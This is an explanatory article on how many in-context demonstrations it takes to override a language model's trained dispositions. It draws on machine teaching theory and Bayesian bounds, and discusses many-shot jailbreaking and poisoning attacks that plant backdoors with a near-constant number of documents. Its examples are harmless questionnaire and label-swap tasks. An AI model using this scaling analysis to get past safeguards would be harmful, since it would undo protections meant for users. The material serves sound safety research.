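# How many demonstrations it takes to teach a language model an unwanted behavior in context

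## Examples in a prompt as a way of teaching

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behavior caused by the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). It usually involves putting worked examples before a new query, each pairing a query with a response for the model to imitate. Researchers call each pair a demonstration, or shot, and use n for the number of them. People mostly use demonstrations for ordinary tasks such as translation, but they can also lead a model to behave in ways its developers trained it to avoid. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that five demonstrations had no effect on one commercial model's refusals, but 256 reliably overrode them.

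In machine teaching, a part of learning theory, a teacher who knows both the target and the learner picks examples that bring the learner to the target. The theory gives the size of the smallest set that works. If a language model reading a prompt behaves like such a learner, the theory should predict how many demonstrations it takes to teach the model an unwanted behavior. Comparing that prediction with the number a model actually needs is meaningful only if both numbers count the same thing, and by default they do not.

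### How a prompt changes the next response

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a response, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it. Demonstrations in the prompt are part of that text, and they affect the response only by changing these probabilities.

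Demonstrations work because of pre-training, in which developers adjust a model's weights until it predicts well how documents continue. A document that opens with ten English sentences, each followed by its French translation, will probably continue the same way, so a model that predicts well gives that continuation a high probability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of demonstrations on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. With no change to its weights, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt.

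"Learning" may be too strong a word for this. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognizes one from its training. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell across 12 models. Much of the benefit came from showing the model the set of possible labels, the kind of input and the layout. If demonstrations mostly point to a behavior that the model can already produce, the number needed should depend more on how unlikely the behavior was to begin with than on how complicated it is.

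Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) give a more mechanical description in *Learning without training*. They analyzed the transformer block, the repeated unit of these models, in which an attention layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and feeds the result to a small neural network. They proved that running the block with a context gives the same output as running it without the context but with a small, highly structured change to that network's weights. A prompt can therefore have the same effect as a weight change, but only while it is present.

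The context window limits how long a prompt can be. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text that a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 demonstrations. By early 2023 a typical window was about 4,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Claude Fable 5.2 now has a window of a million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra has one of 1,050,000, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. At Anthropic's rate of roughly 500 pages to 200,000 tokens, a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Hundreds of demonstrations, too many for GPT-3's window in 2020, now take up a small fraction of these windows.

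### What post-training adds

After pre-training alone, a model will continue a rude dialogue as readily as a polite one. Post-training then uses supervised examples or reinforcement learning to give it dispositions, such as answering helpfully and refusing harmful requests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the model then predicts.

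*The persona selection model* formally describes the Assistant in terms of probabilities. Pre-training produces a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful and some manipulative. Each training dialogue shifts probability toward the Assistants that would have responded that way. The result is still a distribution, and the text of a prompt shifts it further. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and it does not depend on any claim about how the network carries out these shifts. The account is useful here because it treats post-training and demonstrations as comparable sources of evidence about how the Assistant behaves.

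Prompt examples and post-training can even substitute for each other. Before post-training became standard, one way to make a purely predictive model act as an assistant was to begin the prompt with sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 example that used fourteen. Demonstrations of unwanted behavior work by the same process, but on a model whose weights already favor the wanted behavior. The unwanted behavior's share of the initial distribution is its prior weight, π. Post-training makes π small, but nothing in this account makes it zero.

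### Two harmless cases of unwanted behavior

"Unwanted" here means only that a model's training makes the behavior unlikely. Two cases show this without any dangerous content.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses personality questionnaires, in sets of 1,000 statements, that ask the model whether it would say each statement. One set describes a psychopathic character. Typical items of this kind, printed in *PICLe* (2024), are a statement that other people's feelings do not matter, to which the callous answer is yes, and a statement about feeling remorse after hurting someone, to which the callous answer is no. A post-trained model denies having this character. Each demonstration pairs a statement with the callous answer, and the test is whether the model then gives the callous answer to a new statement.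 In Bigelow and colleagues' sets, "yes" is the answer that fits the character for exactly half of the statements, so a model that always answered "yes" would match the character only half the time.

The other case is a sentiment task with swapped labels. In the two-label version, the demonstrations label every positive sentence "negative" and every negative sentence "positive". A model's resistance to learning this pattern comes from the ordinary meanings of the words rather than from safety training, though post-training can add to it. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) cites earlier evidence that instruction tuning made models less able to follow swapped labels.

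Early results made the swap look like something that only large models could manage. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) scored models against the true labels, so that a model which fully adopted the swap would get 0%. GPT-3 models sank to the level of guessing and no lower, while larger models from other families went below it. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports much the same for small models, whose answers matched the swapped label 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about what a coin would do. (The paper also stresses that its "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that equal the true label and the swapped label at once, and with two opposite labels no answer can.)

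Bigelow and colleagues, however, did get an 8-billion-parameter model to adopt swapped labels, in a version with three labels taken from financial news. This took substantially more demonstrations than the questionnaires did. A model that fails to adopt a behavior after a given number of demonstrations may not have seen enough.

### What a count of demonstrations can mean

The question of how many examples a learner needs for a given target has at least three answers. The first is the size of the smallest teaching set, meaning a set of examples chosen by someone who knows the target. For the hardest target in a class, this size is called the teaching dimension. The second is the number of examples needed when they are drawn at random from a pool. The third is the length of the prompt in tokens, which the context window limits.

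A learner can need far fewer examples when a teacher chooses them than when they are drawn at random. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that must locate a cutoff between 0 and 1, where points below the cutoff are labeled "negative" and points above it "positive". A teacher who knows the cutoff can teach it to within 0.001 with two points placed 0.001 apart, one just below the cutoff and one just above. Random points must be drawn until two happen to fall that close together on either side of the cutoff. This takes on the order of 1,000 points, because the average gap between n random points is about 1/n. For an accuracy of one in a million, the teacher still needs two points, while random drawing needs about a million.

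Experiments on language models mostly measure how many randomly drawn demonstrations a model needs. At each value of n, Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random sequences of demonstrations, and Anil and colleagues also define their main score as an average over demonstrations drawn from a distribution. Random drawing was the custom from the start. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) describes the GPT-3 procedure as joining up to 32 randomly drawn examples to the input. This method is known to be less effective than it could be, since *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) found that results fluctuated significantly with the examples used and set out to select them instead. A measured count of 100 therefore does not refute a theoretical minimum of five. The 100 random demonstrations might contain only as much information as five good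 ones, or the theory might describe the learner badly, and the count alone is not enough to determine which.

The same number of demonstrations can fill very different numbers of tokens. If a questionnaire item takes 30 tokens and a written answer with its query takes 300, then 128 demonstrations take 3,840 tokens in one case and 38,400 in the other. Longer demonstrations can also give the model more information. In a GPT-3 experiment in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), five examples of about twice the usual length produced about 56% of the improvement from using ten short examples instead of five. The gain in accuracy was under one percentage point on one task, but even this small effect shows that the number of demonstrations and prompt length are not interchangeable.

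### Scoring success

The obvious way to score the behavior is to sample many responses, have a classifier or a person judge each one, and report the percentage that are unwanted. The alternative is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular unwanted response. The model computes this probability directly, so no sampling is needed. A lower NLL means the response is more likely.

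The two scores differ most when the behavior is rare. An NLL of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005, and an NLL of 5 to about 0.007, so demonstrations that lower the NLL from 10 to 5 make the response almost 150 times as likely. Yet someone who samples 100 responses will almost certainly see no unwanted ones at an NLL of 10 and has an even chance of seeing none at 5, so the measured rate may stay at zero.

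| NLL (nats) | Probability of the unwanted response | Expected number in 1,000 samples | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | −10.0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 7 | −5.0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 135 | −1.9 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 905 | +2.3 |

Anil and colleagues chose log-probabilities for this reason, to detect changes while success is still very rare. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) adds a second use: a trend in NLL lets researchers estimate what would happen with more demonstrations than the window holds. (Many-shot jailbreaking is the practice of overriding a model's refusals with a long prompt full of demonstrations of compliance.)

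The table holds for a single query, but an average NLL over many queries does not convert to a probability in the same way. If half the queries have an NLL of 0.1 and the other half 9.9, the model gives the unwanted response about 45% of the time, even though the average NLL is 5, which for a single query would mean 0.7%. Long responses add another problem. For written answers in a deception category, Anil and colleagues' plots show NLLs above 500, a probability so small that no one would ever see that exact answer. The model may still comply every time, since there are countless ways to word a compliant answer and the NLL measures only one. For long answers, the direction and speed of change in the NLL are therefore informative, but its absolute level is not. One-word answers, like those on the questionnaire, avoid this problem.

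### Log-odds and the question of growth

The last column of the table uses the scale on which the theory is simplest. The odds of a response with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, in units called nats. Even odds are zero nats, and each further nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. For a behavior with prior weight π, the log-odds against it at the start are

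L = log((1−π)/π),

which is 4.6 nats for π = 0.01 and 9.2 for π = 0.0001.

By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues treat demonstrations as evidence in this sense. Δ, also in nats, is the amount that one demonstration adds in favor of the unwanted behavior. The crossover point N* is the number of demonstrations at which these additions total L and the unwanted behavior becomes as likely as the trained one.

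How N* changes as the trained disposition gets stronger determines how much protection further training gives against a long prompt. Suppose that ten demonstrations tip a model for which π is one in a hundred, and that further training lowers π to one in ten thousand. If N* does not depend on π, just as the two points in the cutoff example do not depend on the accuracy, ten demonstrations will still be enough, and the extra training gives no protection. If N* grows in proportion to L, it will take twenty demonstrations. If N* grows in proportion to 1/π, it will take a thousand. Only in this last case does making a behavior rare also make it hard to teach.

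## The smallest set of examples that teaches a learner

The number of demonstrations that classical machine teaching predicts does not depend on how strongly a model's training opposes the behavior. This is because, in the theory, an example either eliminates a hypothesis by contradicting it or leaves it unchanged.

### Eliminating the alternatives

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) start with a set of items and a class of concepts. A concept is a rule that labels every item positive or negative. The learner knows the class but not which concept in it is the target. The teacher shows the learner some items with their correct labels.

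A version-space learner keeps every concept that agrees with all the examples so far, and the set of these concepts is its version space. Each new example removes the concepts that disagree with it. A teaching set for a concept c is a set of examples that leaves c as the only concept in the version space. TD(c) is the size of the smallest teaching set for c, and the teaching dimension of a class C is the largest TD(c) among the concepts in C.

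Goldman and Kearns required a teaching set to work for every learner whose answer agrees with the examples. This rules out collusion, in which the teacher and learner agree beforehand on a code, such as the seventh item standing for the seventh concept. One example, with any label, would then be enough to teach any concept.

In the cutoff example from the previous section, the teacher's two points rule out every other cutoff. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) uses a version with the integers from 1 to 10 as items and eleven possible cutoffs. To teach that the positives begin at 9, the teacher labels 8 negative and 9 positive. A cutoff at either end of the range takes only one example.

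The number of random examples needed grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. A learner that chooses which items to ask about needs far fewer, because each question can halve the remaining interval. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it needs around 10 questions for an error of 0.001.

Choosing the examples does not always help so much. Suppose a class has N items and N+1 concepts. For each item, one concept labels it positive and everything else negative. The remaining concept, the empty set, labels everything negative. In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) give how many examples each concept needs. A single-item concept needs one, since no other concept labels that item positive. The empty set needs all N, because each negative label eliminates only one single-item concept, so one still fits after N−1 labels. With 1,000 items, the teaching dimension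 is therefore 1,000, even though every concept except the empty set needs only one example. Goldman and Kearns proved that no class of the same size can have a higher teaching dimension, and that removing the empty set lowers it to 1.

With the labels reversed, the same class illustrates a difficulty in teaching a behavior by example. The target is "behave this way on every query", and each rival is "behave this way on every query except one". Excluding all the rivals takes a demonstration for every query, but only because the learner must identify the target exactly. A learner that settles on a rival is wrong about one query in N, and an experimenter who scores average success over many queries would hardly notice. Rivals that nearly match the target can make a teaching dimension very large, but they cannot explain why a model still fails on most queries after five demonstrations.

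### Adding an order of preference

A version-space learner treats all the surviving concepts alike, whereas a trained model favors some behaviors over others from the start. Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, therefore gave the learner a ranking of the concepts. The learner adopts the highest-ranking concept that agrees with the examples. The teacher no longer has to eliminate the concepts that rank below the target, since the learner would pass over them anyway. The cost of teaching c is then

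TD(c) within the class C minus all concepts that rank below c,

which is the classical quantity for a smaller class.

For the class of single items plus the empty set, the worst-case number of examples depends on where the learner ranks the empty set. A learner that ranks it first adopts it with no examples and needs one example to learn any single item, so the worst case over the class falls from N to 1. A learner that ranks the single items first still needs N examples to learn the empty set, because the examples must rule out all N single items.

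A ranking can even make an impossible teaching task easy. Suppose the concepts are the intervals from 0 up to some number a, and the teacher must convey a exactly. No finite set of examples can do this for a version-space learner, because some slightly longer interval always fits too. If the learner prefers shorter intervals, the teacher only needs to label a as positive. That example rules out every shorter interval, and the learner ranks the longer ones lower. Gao and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable ranking, six examples are enough to teach any flat boundary in any number of dimensions.

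Many ordinary learning algorithms have such a ranking built in. *The Teaching Complexity of Erasing Pattern Languages With Bounded Variable Frequency* (Gao, 2019) gives the example of an algorithm that favors hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In one class of text patterns Gao studied, adding a ranking lowers the teaching dimension from two to one.

The usual safeguard against collusion is Goldman and Mathias's condition that once a teaching set has led the learner to the target, further correct examples must not lead it away. Preference-based teaching meets this condition, although its agreed ranking might look like another form of collusion. Kirkpatrick and colleagues later found the model that meets the condition with the fewest examples, which they call no-clash teaching. It requires only that no two concepts are each consistent with the other's teaching set. For the class of four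 pairs {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, this reduces the number of examples needed from two to one.

How this minimum compares with the cost of random examples was an open question for years. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of items that its concepts can label in every possible way, and it governs how many random examples a learner needs. Liu (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, gives a proof that the no-clash cost of a finite class is never higher than its VC dimension. (*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), which appeared seven months later, still presents this as a question.)

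### The first prediction: a constant cost

Suppose post-training gives a model only a ranking of behaviors, with the trained behavior somewhere above the unwanted one. In the questionnaire about a callous character, for example, four rules could govern the answers: the trained rule, which is to deny having the character; the callous rule; "always answer yes"; and "always answer no". The callous rule ranks last.

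A demonstration in which the callous answer is "yes" eliminates the trained rule and "always answer no", but "always answer yes" still fits. A demonstration in which the callous answer is "no" eliminates "always answer yes". Two demonstrations, one of each kind, therefore teach the callous rule. If an experimenter draws statements at random, and the callous answer is "yes" for half of them, it takes three draws on average to get one of each kind. Ten draws are all of one kind about once in 500 times.

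This calculation uses only the order in which the model ranks the rules, not how strongly it favors the trained one. Further training might make the callous answer a thousand times less likely, but the callous rule would still rank last and two demonstrations would still teach it. The first prediction is therefore that, however strong the training was, overriding a trained disposition takes only enough examples to contradict every rival that does not rank below the unwanted behavior. In the previous section's notation, N* does not depend on the prior weight π.

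Training can still raise the number of demonstrations needed by changing the order of the rules. If the callous rule had ranked second, just below the trained rule, one demonstration would have been enough to teach it, but in last place it takes two. Once the unwanted behavior ranks last, the number of demonstrations needed equals its classical TD(c), and further training on the same set of rivals can't raise it.

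The prediction is about how the number of demonstrations needed grows as training becomes stronger, and that number could be large. A real model's behavior could follow far more than four rules, including conditional ones such as "callous about strangers, kind about family". Each such rule that ranks above the target may take another example to eliminate. A measured requirement of 100 demonstrations would fit the prediction if it stayed near 100 under stronger training.

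The weak point is the assumption that one contradiction eliminates a rival hypothesis for good. That makes sense for a rule without exceptions, but a language model's trained disposition is probabilistic. If a model gives callous answers 1% of the time, one callous answer in the prompt is unlikely under its trained disposition but does not contradict it. A Bayesian learner gives its hypotheses probabilities instead of ranks, so the number of demonstrations it needs does depend on how strong its starting preference is.

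### Teaching as an optimization problem

Many learners do not eliminate anything. They adjust numerical parameters to fit the data, and usually pay a penalty for large values. To cover learners of every kind, Zhu and colleagues write teaching as one optimization problem wrapped around another:

minimize TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η·TeachingCost(D) over training sets D,

subject to θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

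In the first line, the teacher looks for a training set D that brings the learner's parameters θ̂ close to the target at low cost, with η setting the balance between closeness and cost. In the second line, the learner computes θ̂ from D. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the cost is the number of examples, and the risk is zero if the target is the only member of the version space and infinite otherwise.

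The best examples depend on the learner. Ridge regression, for instance, fits a line to data but penalizes steep slopes. If the target is a rising line through the origin, a single point on that line gives a slope that is too shallow. One example can still teach the line exactly, but the teacher has to place it above the line by an amount that depends on λ, the weight of the penalty. The teacher therefore needs to know λ to choose the example.

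The smallest teaching set is also hard to find in general. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding it is equivalent to the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together cover a given collection. Each example covers the rival hypotheses it eliminates. Even simple versions are NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method that solves every case.

Liu and Zhu worked out the smallest number of examples needed to teach ridge regression and two common classifiers, the support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression. The table gives their figures for learners without an offset term, where θ* stands for the target parameters and ‖θ*‖ for their length.

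| Goal | Learner | Smallest number of examples | If λ‖θ*‖² = 10 | If λ‖θ*‖² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact parameters | SVM | λ‖θ*‖², rounded up | 10 | 100 |
| Exact parameters | Logistic regression | λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785, rounded up | 36 | 360 |
| Decision boundary | SVM or logistic regression | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the goal is to teach exact parameters, the two classifiers behave differently from a learner with a ranking. Liu and Zhu observe that the penalty acts as a prior, and that a heavier one takes more examples to overcome. A penalty ten times as heavy takes ten times as many examples, because each example can move the learner only a limited amount toward the target parameters. Ridge regression has no such limit because its labels are numbers, and the teacher can make one label as large as necessary. A demonstration's response is text,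 so the classifiers are probably the closer comparison.

In the last row, one example is enough to put every item on the correct side of the boundary, whatever the penalty (two for learners with an offset). We can infer little from this constant about how many examples it takes to reverse an existing inclination. The penalty in these learners pulls the parameters toward zero, where the classifier favors neither side and a very small change in the parameters decides the classification. A model that developers have trained to refuse already favors one side before it sees any examples.

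The same mathematics applies whether the teacher is helpful or hostile. In data poisoning, an attacker alters a training set so that the learner ends up with parameters θ* that the attacker chose. Zhu and colleagues write this as minimizing ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖, where θ̂ is what the learner computes from the altered set, δ is the change to the data, and η is the weight given to the size of that change. In their example, an attacker sends emails designed to shift the threshold of a spam filter that keeps adjusting to new mail. Unwanted demonstrations in a prompt partly resemble data poisoning, since they affect the model's responses much as training data would but don't change its weights.

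*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents in the pre-training data compromised models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The number needed stayed nearly constant even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

This is weak evidence that the number of demonstrations needed in a prompt stays constant. The experimenters trained each successive model on more clean text, but that isn't the same as training them more against the planted behavior. That behavior was a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger. Ordinary text may contain no examples of how to respond to the trigger, so adding more of it may not train the model against the behavior.

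### When one example is very long

A teaching set with few examples can still take up a lot of space. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The Teaching Size*, studied a learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. Each example is an input with its correct output. The learner tries programs from shortest to longest and keeps the first one that fits all the examples.

For any string, a single example with an empty input and that string as the output is enough to teach the shortest program that prints it. There are infinitely many strings but only finitely many examples below any given length, so for any length limit, some concepts with a teaching dimension of 1 need a longer example. Telle and colleagues propose measuring the teaching size instead, which is the number of bits in the shortest set of examples that works.

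One of their programs moves the first symbol of a string to the end, so that 10010 becomes 00101. This example alone does not teach the program, because a shorter program that drops the first symbol and always adds a 1 to the end also fits. A second example, in which 0100 becomes 1000, rules out that program and every other shorter one. In terms of preference-based teaching, the learner ranks the shorter programs above the intended one, and the second example serves only to contradict them.

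Telle and colleagues also ran the procedure on all sets of examples with up to seven symbols in total, and these sets taught 5,062 different programs. For most programs, the smallest set contained two or three very short examples. It contained one example for 663 programs, two for 2,563, three for 1,689 and four for 147.

For a prompt, teaching size corresponds roughly to the number of tokens, so the prompt may be long even if one or two demonstrations are enough in theory.

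### A teacher who does not know the learner

All the small numbers so far depend on the teacher knowing which hypotheses the learner might adopt and, in preference-based teaching, how the learner ranks them. Nobody has such a list for a language model. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher who knows neither the hypotheses nor the learning method and must give all the examples without seeing how the learner responds. They found that, in general, such a teacher can do no better than giving random examples.

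One proof by Dasgupta and colleagues uses items with k numerical features, whose values are all positive for a positive item and all negative for a negative item. The learner places a cutoff on a single feature, but the teacher does not know which one. They arrange 2k items so that a different pair, one positive and one negative, lies closest to zero on each feature. A teacher who knew the feature would only need to label that feature's pair, but one who doesn't has to label all 2k items. If the teacher left one out, a learner using the corresponding feature could put its cutoff on the wrong side of the missing item.

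If the teacher can tolerate an error of ε, the number of examples is on the order of d/ε, where d is the VC dimension. This number grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does when examples are drawn at random. A well-informed teacher avoids this growth in the cutoff example.

The result covers the worst case, and the proofs use classes constructed to make teaching hard. Someone who writes demonstrations for a language model knows a fair amount about how such models respond and may well do better than random drawing. But a researcher who draws demonstrations from a pool without considering the particular model has no theoretical reason to expect two or three to be enough.

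Interaction removes much of the disadvantage. In the protocol that Dasgupta and colleagues analyze, the teacher gives a few examples, tests the learner's current classifier on the items to find its mistakes, and then chooses the next examples from among those mistakes. If t is the size of the best teaching set, X the set of items and H the learner's class of hypotheses, the expected number of examples is at most

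(1 + t·log₂(2|X|)) · ln(|H|/δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a cutoff among a million items, with t = 2 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 690. A teacher who knew that the learner was looking for a cutoff would need two, and in the worst case a teacher who neither knew this nor could test the learner would have to label the full million. The saving is in examples and not in effort, because the teacher has to test the learner on every item.

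The number can be much smaller in practice. In one experiment on 4,000 artificial data points, the procedure found 19 that brought an SVM to within 0.01 of the accuracy it reached with all of them. For an SVM on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it took 4,445. *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu et al., 2018) reports a related result for learners that update their parameters step by step. A teacher who cannot see the parameters but can quiz the learner still teaches faster than random examples would.

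Interaction helps because the teacher finds out what the learner is like. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) considers a teacher who already knows this and can also watch the learner's progress. If the learner picks at random from the hypotheses consistent with the examples so far, or follows one fixed ranking of them, adapting the examples to its progress does not speed up teaching. The paper proposes a learner whose preferences for its next hypothesis depend on the one it holds now. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) later gave a single definition that covers both fixed and changing preferences and includes the earlier teaching models as special cases. If a language model's preferences shift in this way as it reads, the number of demonstrations needed to teach it may depend on their order as well as on which ones the prompt contains.

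## Bounds for a learner that starts out against the behavior

If a language model learns from demonstrations as a Bayesian learner would, by revising the probabilities of hypotheses instead of eliminating them, the number of demonstrations required grows in proportion to L, the log-odds against the unwanted behavior. Two published bounds have this form. With values that researchers have estimated for real models, both bounds fall between two and eight sentences.

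### Overcoming a wrong prior

Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, worked out how a teacher should choose examples for such a learner. The teacher knows the target θ*, the learner's prior (its probabilities before it sees any examples) and how the learner scores each example. The teacher then looks for the set of examples D that minimizes

−log p(θ* | D) + effort(D).

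This is the balance of error and effort from the previous section, adapted to a Bayesian learner. The error is zero when the learner gives the target a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The effort is usually a fixed amount c per example.

In one of Zhu's examples, the learner must decide which of two bell curves generates a series of numbers. Both curves have a variance of 1/2. The target is centered at −1/4 and its rival at +1/4, so a number x adds −x nats to the log-odds in favor of the target. Zhu restricts the teacher to numbers between −d and d. The best choice is to repeat −d, and each copy adds d nats. For a learner that starts at even odds, the best number of copies is

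n = (1/d)·log(d/c − 1), rounded to a whole number.

With d = 1 and c = 0.1, the best number of examples is 2. If c is at least half of d, the best number is zero, because the benefit of an example is no greater than c.

The same minimization works for a learner that starts with log-odds of L against the target. The best number of examples becomes (L + log(d/c − 1))/d, so the prior adds L/d examples. For L = 9.2, a prior weight of one in ten thousand on the target, the teacher needs 11 examples instead of 2.

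A teacher who can use more extreme examples has another way to deal with a wrong prior. Suppose the learner is estimating the mean of a bell curve whose variance σ² it knows. Its prior for the mean is itself a bell curve, with the wrong center μ₀ and variance σ₀². Zhu shows that the n examples should add up to

n·μ* + (σ²/σ₀²)·(μ* − μ₀),

where μ* is the true mean. Say that μ* is 10, μ₀ is 0 and σ²/σ₀² is 4, which gives the prior the same influence as four examples at 0. Four examples at 10 would bring the learner only to 5. The formula gives a total of 80, so the four examples should average 20, and the learner then arrives at exactly 10. The teacher overshoots the target to cancel the prior.

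Random examples from the true curve average 10, so they do not overshoot. They can overcome the prior only by outnumbering it, and it takes 396 of them to bring the learner to 9.9.

The best number of examples in this case is 1/(2c) − σ²/σ₀². If c is 1/16, that is four when σ²/σ₀² is 4 and zero once σ²/σ₀² reaches 8. The number does not depend on how far the prior's center is from the target, and it falls as the prior gets firmer. This is because Zhu's cost depends only on how many examples there are, so the teacher can offset the prior with more extreme examples without adding to the cost. Demonstrations are probably more like the numbers limited to the range from −d to d. A "yes" on a questionnaire cannot be made more callous, so a stronger prior takes more demonstrations to overcome.

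Zhu also compares chosen and random examples. The learner must estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but its prior favors the first outcome. With a penalty of 0.3 per example, the best set found has ten examples: none of the first outcome, two of the second and eight of the third. It scores 2.65 on the combined objective, where lower is better, while ten examples in the true proportions score 4.51 and ten random ones average 4.97. With no penalty, the best strategy is to keep adding examples in nearly the true proportions, and the program had reached 3,215 when it hit its computing limit. Zhu calls this "brute-force teaching", and filling a long prompt with randomly drawn demonstrations is much the same strategy.

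### From the prior to the crossover point

To apply this to a language model, suppose that the probability it gives to any text is a mixture of two components:

P(text) = π·P_u(text) + (1 − π)·P_w(text).

The unwanted component, P_u, shows the unwanted behavior throughout a text, and the wanted component, P_w, shows the behavior the model's developers trained for. This is a two-component version of the distribution over possible Assistants that Marks and colleagues describe.

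The mixture must be over whole texts, with one component producing the entire text. Every demonstration is then evidence about which component that is. If each response came from a newly drawn component, the demonstrations would provide no information about the next response.

Let D stand for n demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the unwanted component after the model reads them are

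[π/(1 − π)] × [P_u(D)/P_w(D)].

The logarithm of the first factor is −L. If the demonstrations are independent of one another within each component, the second factor is a product of n ratios, one for each demonstration, and its logarithm is a sum of n terms. If every term equals Δ, then

log-odds after n demonstrations = −L + Δn.

The log odds of the unwanted component reach zero at the crossover point, N* = L/Δ. After n demonstrations, the model's next response comes from that component with probability 1/(1 + e^(L−Δn)).

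Suppose that on the callous-character questionnaire, the unwanted component gives the callous answer 90% of the time and the wanted component gives it 10% of the time. Each demonstration of a callous answer then adds log 9, or 2.2 nats, of evidence for the unwanted component. If the rates are 99% and 1%, it adds 4.6 nats. With a prior weight π of one in ten thousand, the crossover comes after about four demonstrations in the first case and about two in the second. Before any demonstrations, the model gives callous answers about 10% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second, because the wanted component occasionally gives them too. These rates are much higher than π, so a tester can't measure the prior weight by counting unwanted responses without demonstrations.

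The formula also predicts a sudden change. With L = 9.2 and Δ = 1, the unwanted component's share is 1.5% after five demonstrations, 45% after nine and 99% after fourteen. A higher L delays this rise, but going from 1% to 99% takes 9.2/Δ demonstrations whatever the value of L.

The second prediction is therefore that the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with L. Each time training makes the unwanted component ten times less likely, the crossover comes only 2.3/Δ demonstrations later. If ten demonstrations are enough to produce the behavior in a model whose π is one in a hundred, training would have to lower π to about 10⁻²⁰ to raise that number to a hundred. This assumes that training doesn't change Δ, but it may. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, conjecture from a comparison with a pretrained model that post-training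 lowers π but raises Δ.

The first prediction, that a constant number of demonstrations is enough, is a limiting case of the second. If the wanted component never gives a callous answer, one such answer adds infinitely many nats of evidence against it and outweighs any prior.

### Two published bounds

At the crossover point, the unwanted component's share is only one half. Raising it to 1 − ε requires log-odds of log((1 − ε)/ε), which takes (L + log((1 − ε)/ε))/Δ demonstrations. For ε = 0.01, the extra log term adds 4.6 nats to L.

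Wolf and colleagues arrived at nearly the same expression in a more general setting. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for some behavior and take a model's average score over the sentences it produces. They assume that the unwanted component's average is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that the two components stay distinguishable: after any number of sentences drawn from the unwanted component, the next one adds more than Δ nats of evidence on average. (This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) Their Theorem 1 then guarantees that there is a prompt of

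(1/Δ)·(log 1/π + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

The proof has three steps:

1. The average evidence in n sentences drawn from the unwanted component is more than Δn. At least one sequence must match or exceed the average, and that sequence is the prompt.
2. After this prompt, the whole model's average score is within 2·((1 − π)/π)·e^(−Δn) of the unwanted component's.
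3. Making this difference smaller than ε and solving for n gives the length.

The last step is slightly generous, and log 2 would do in place of log 4.

The bound in Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, has log 2. It counts demonstrations instead of sentences. The harmful half of their Theorem 4.5 states that

n ≥ (1/Δ)·(log 2 + log 1/π + log 1/ε)

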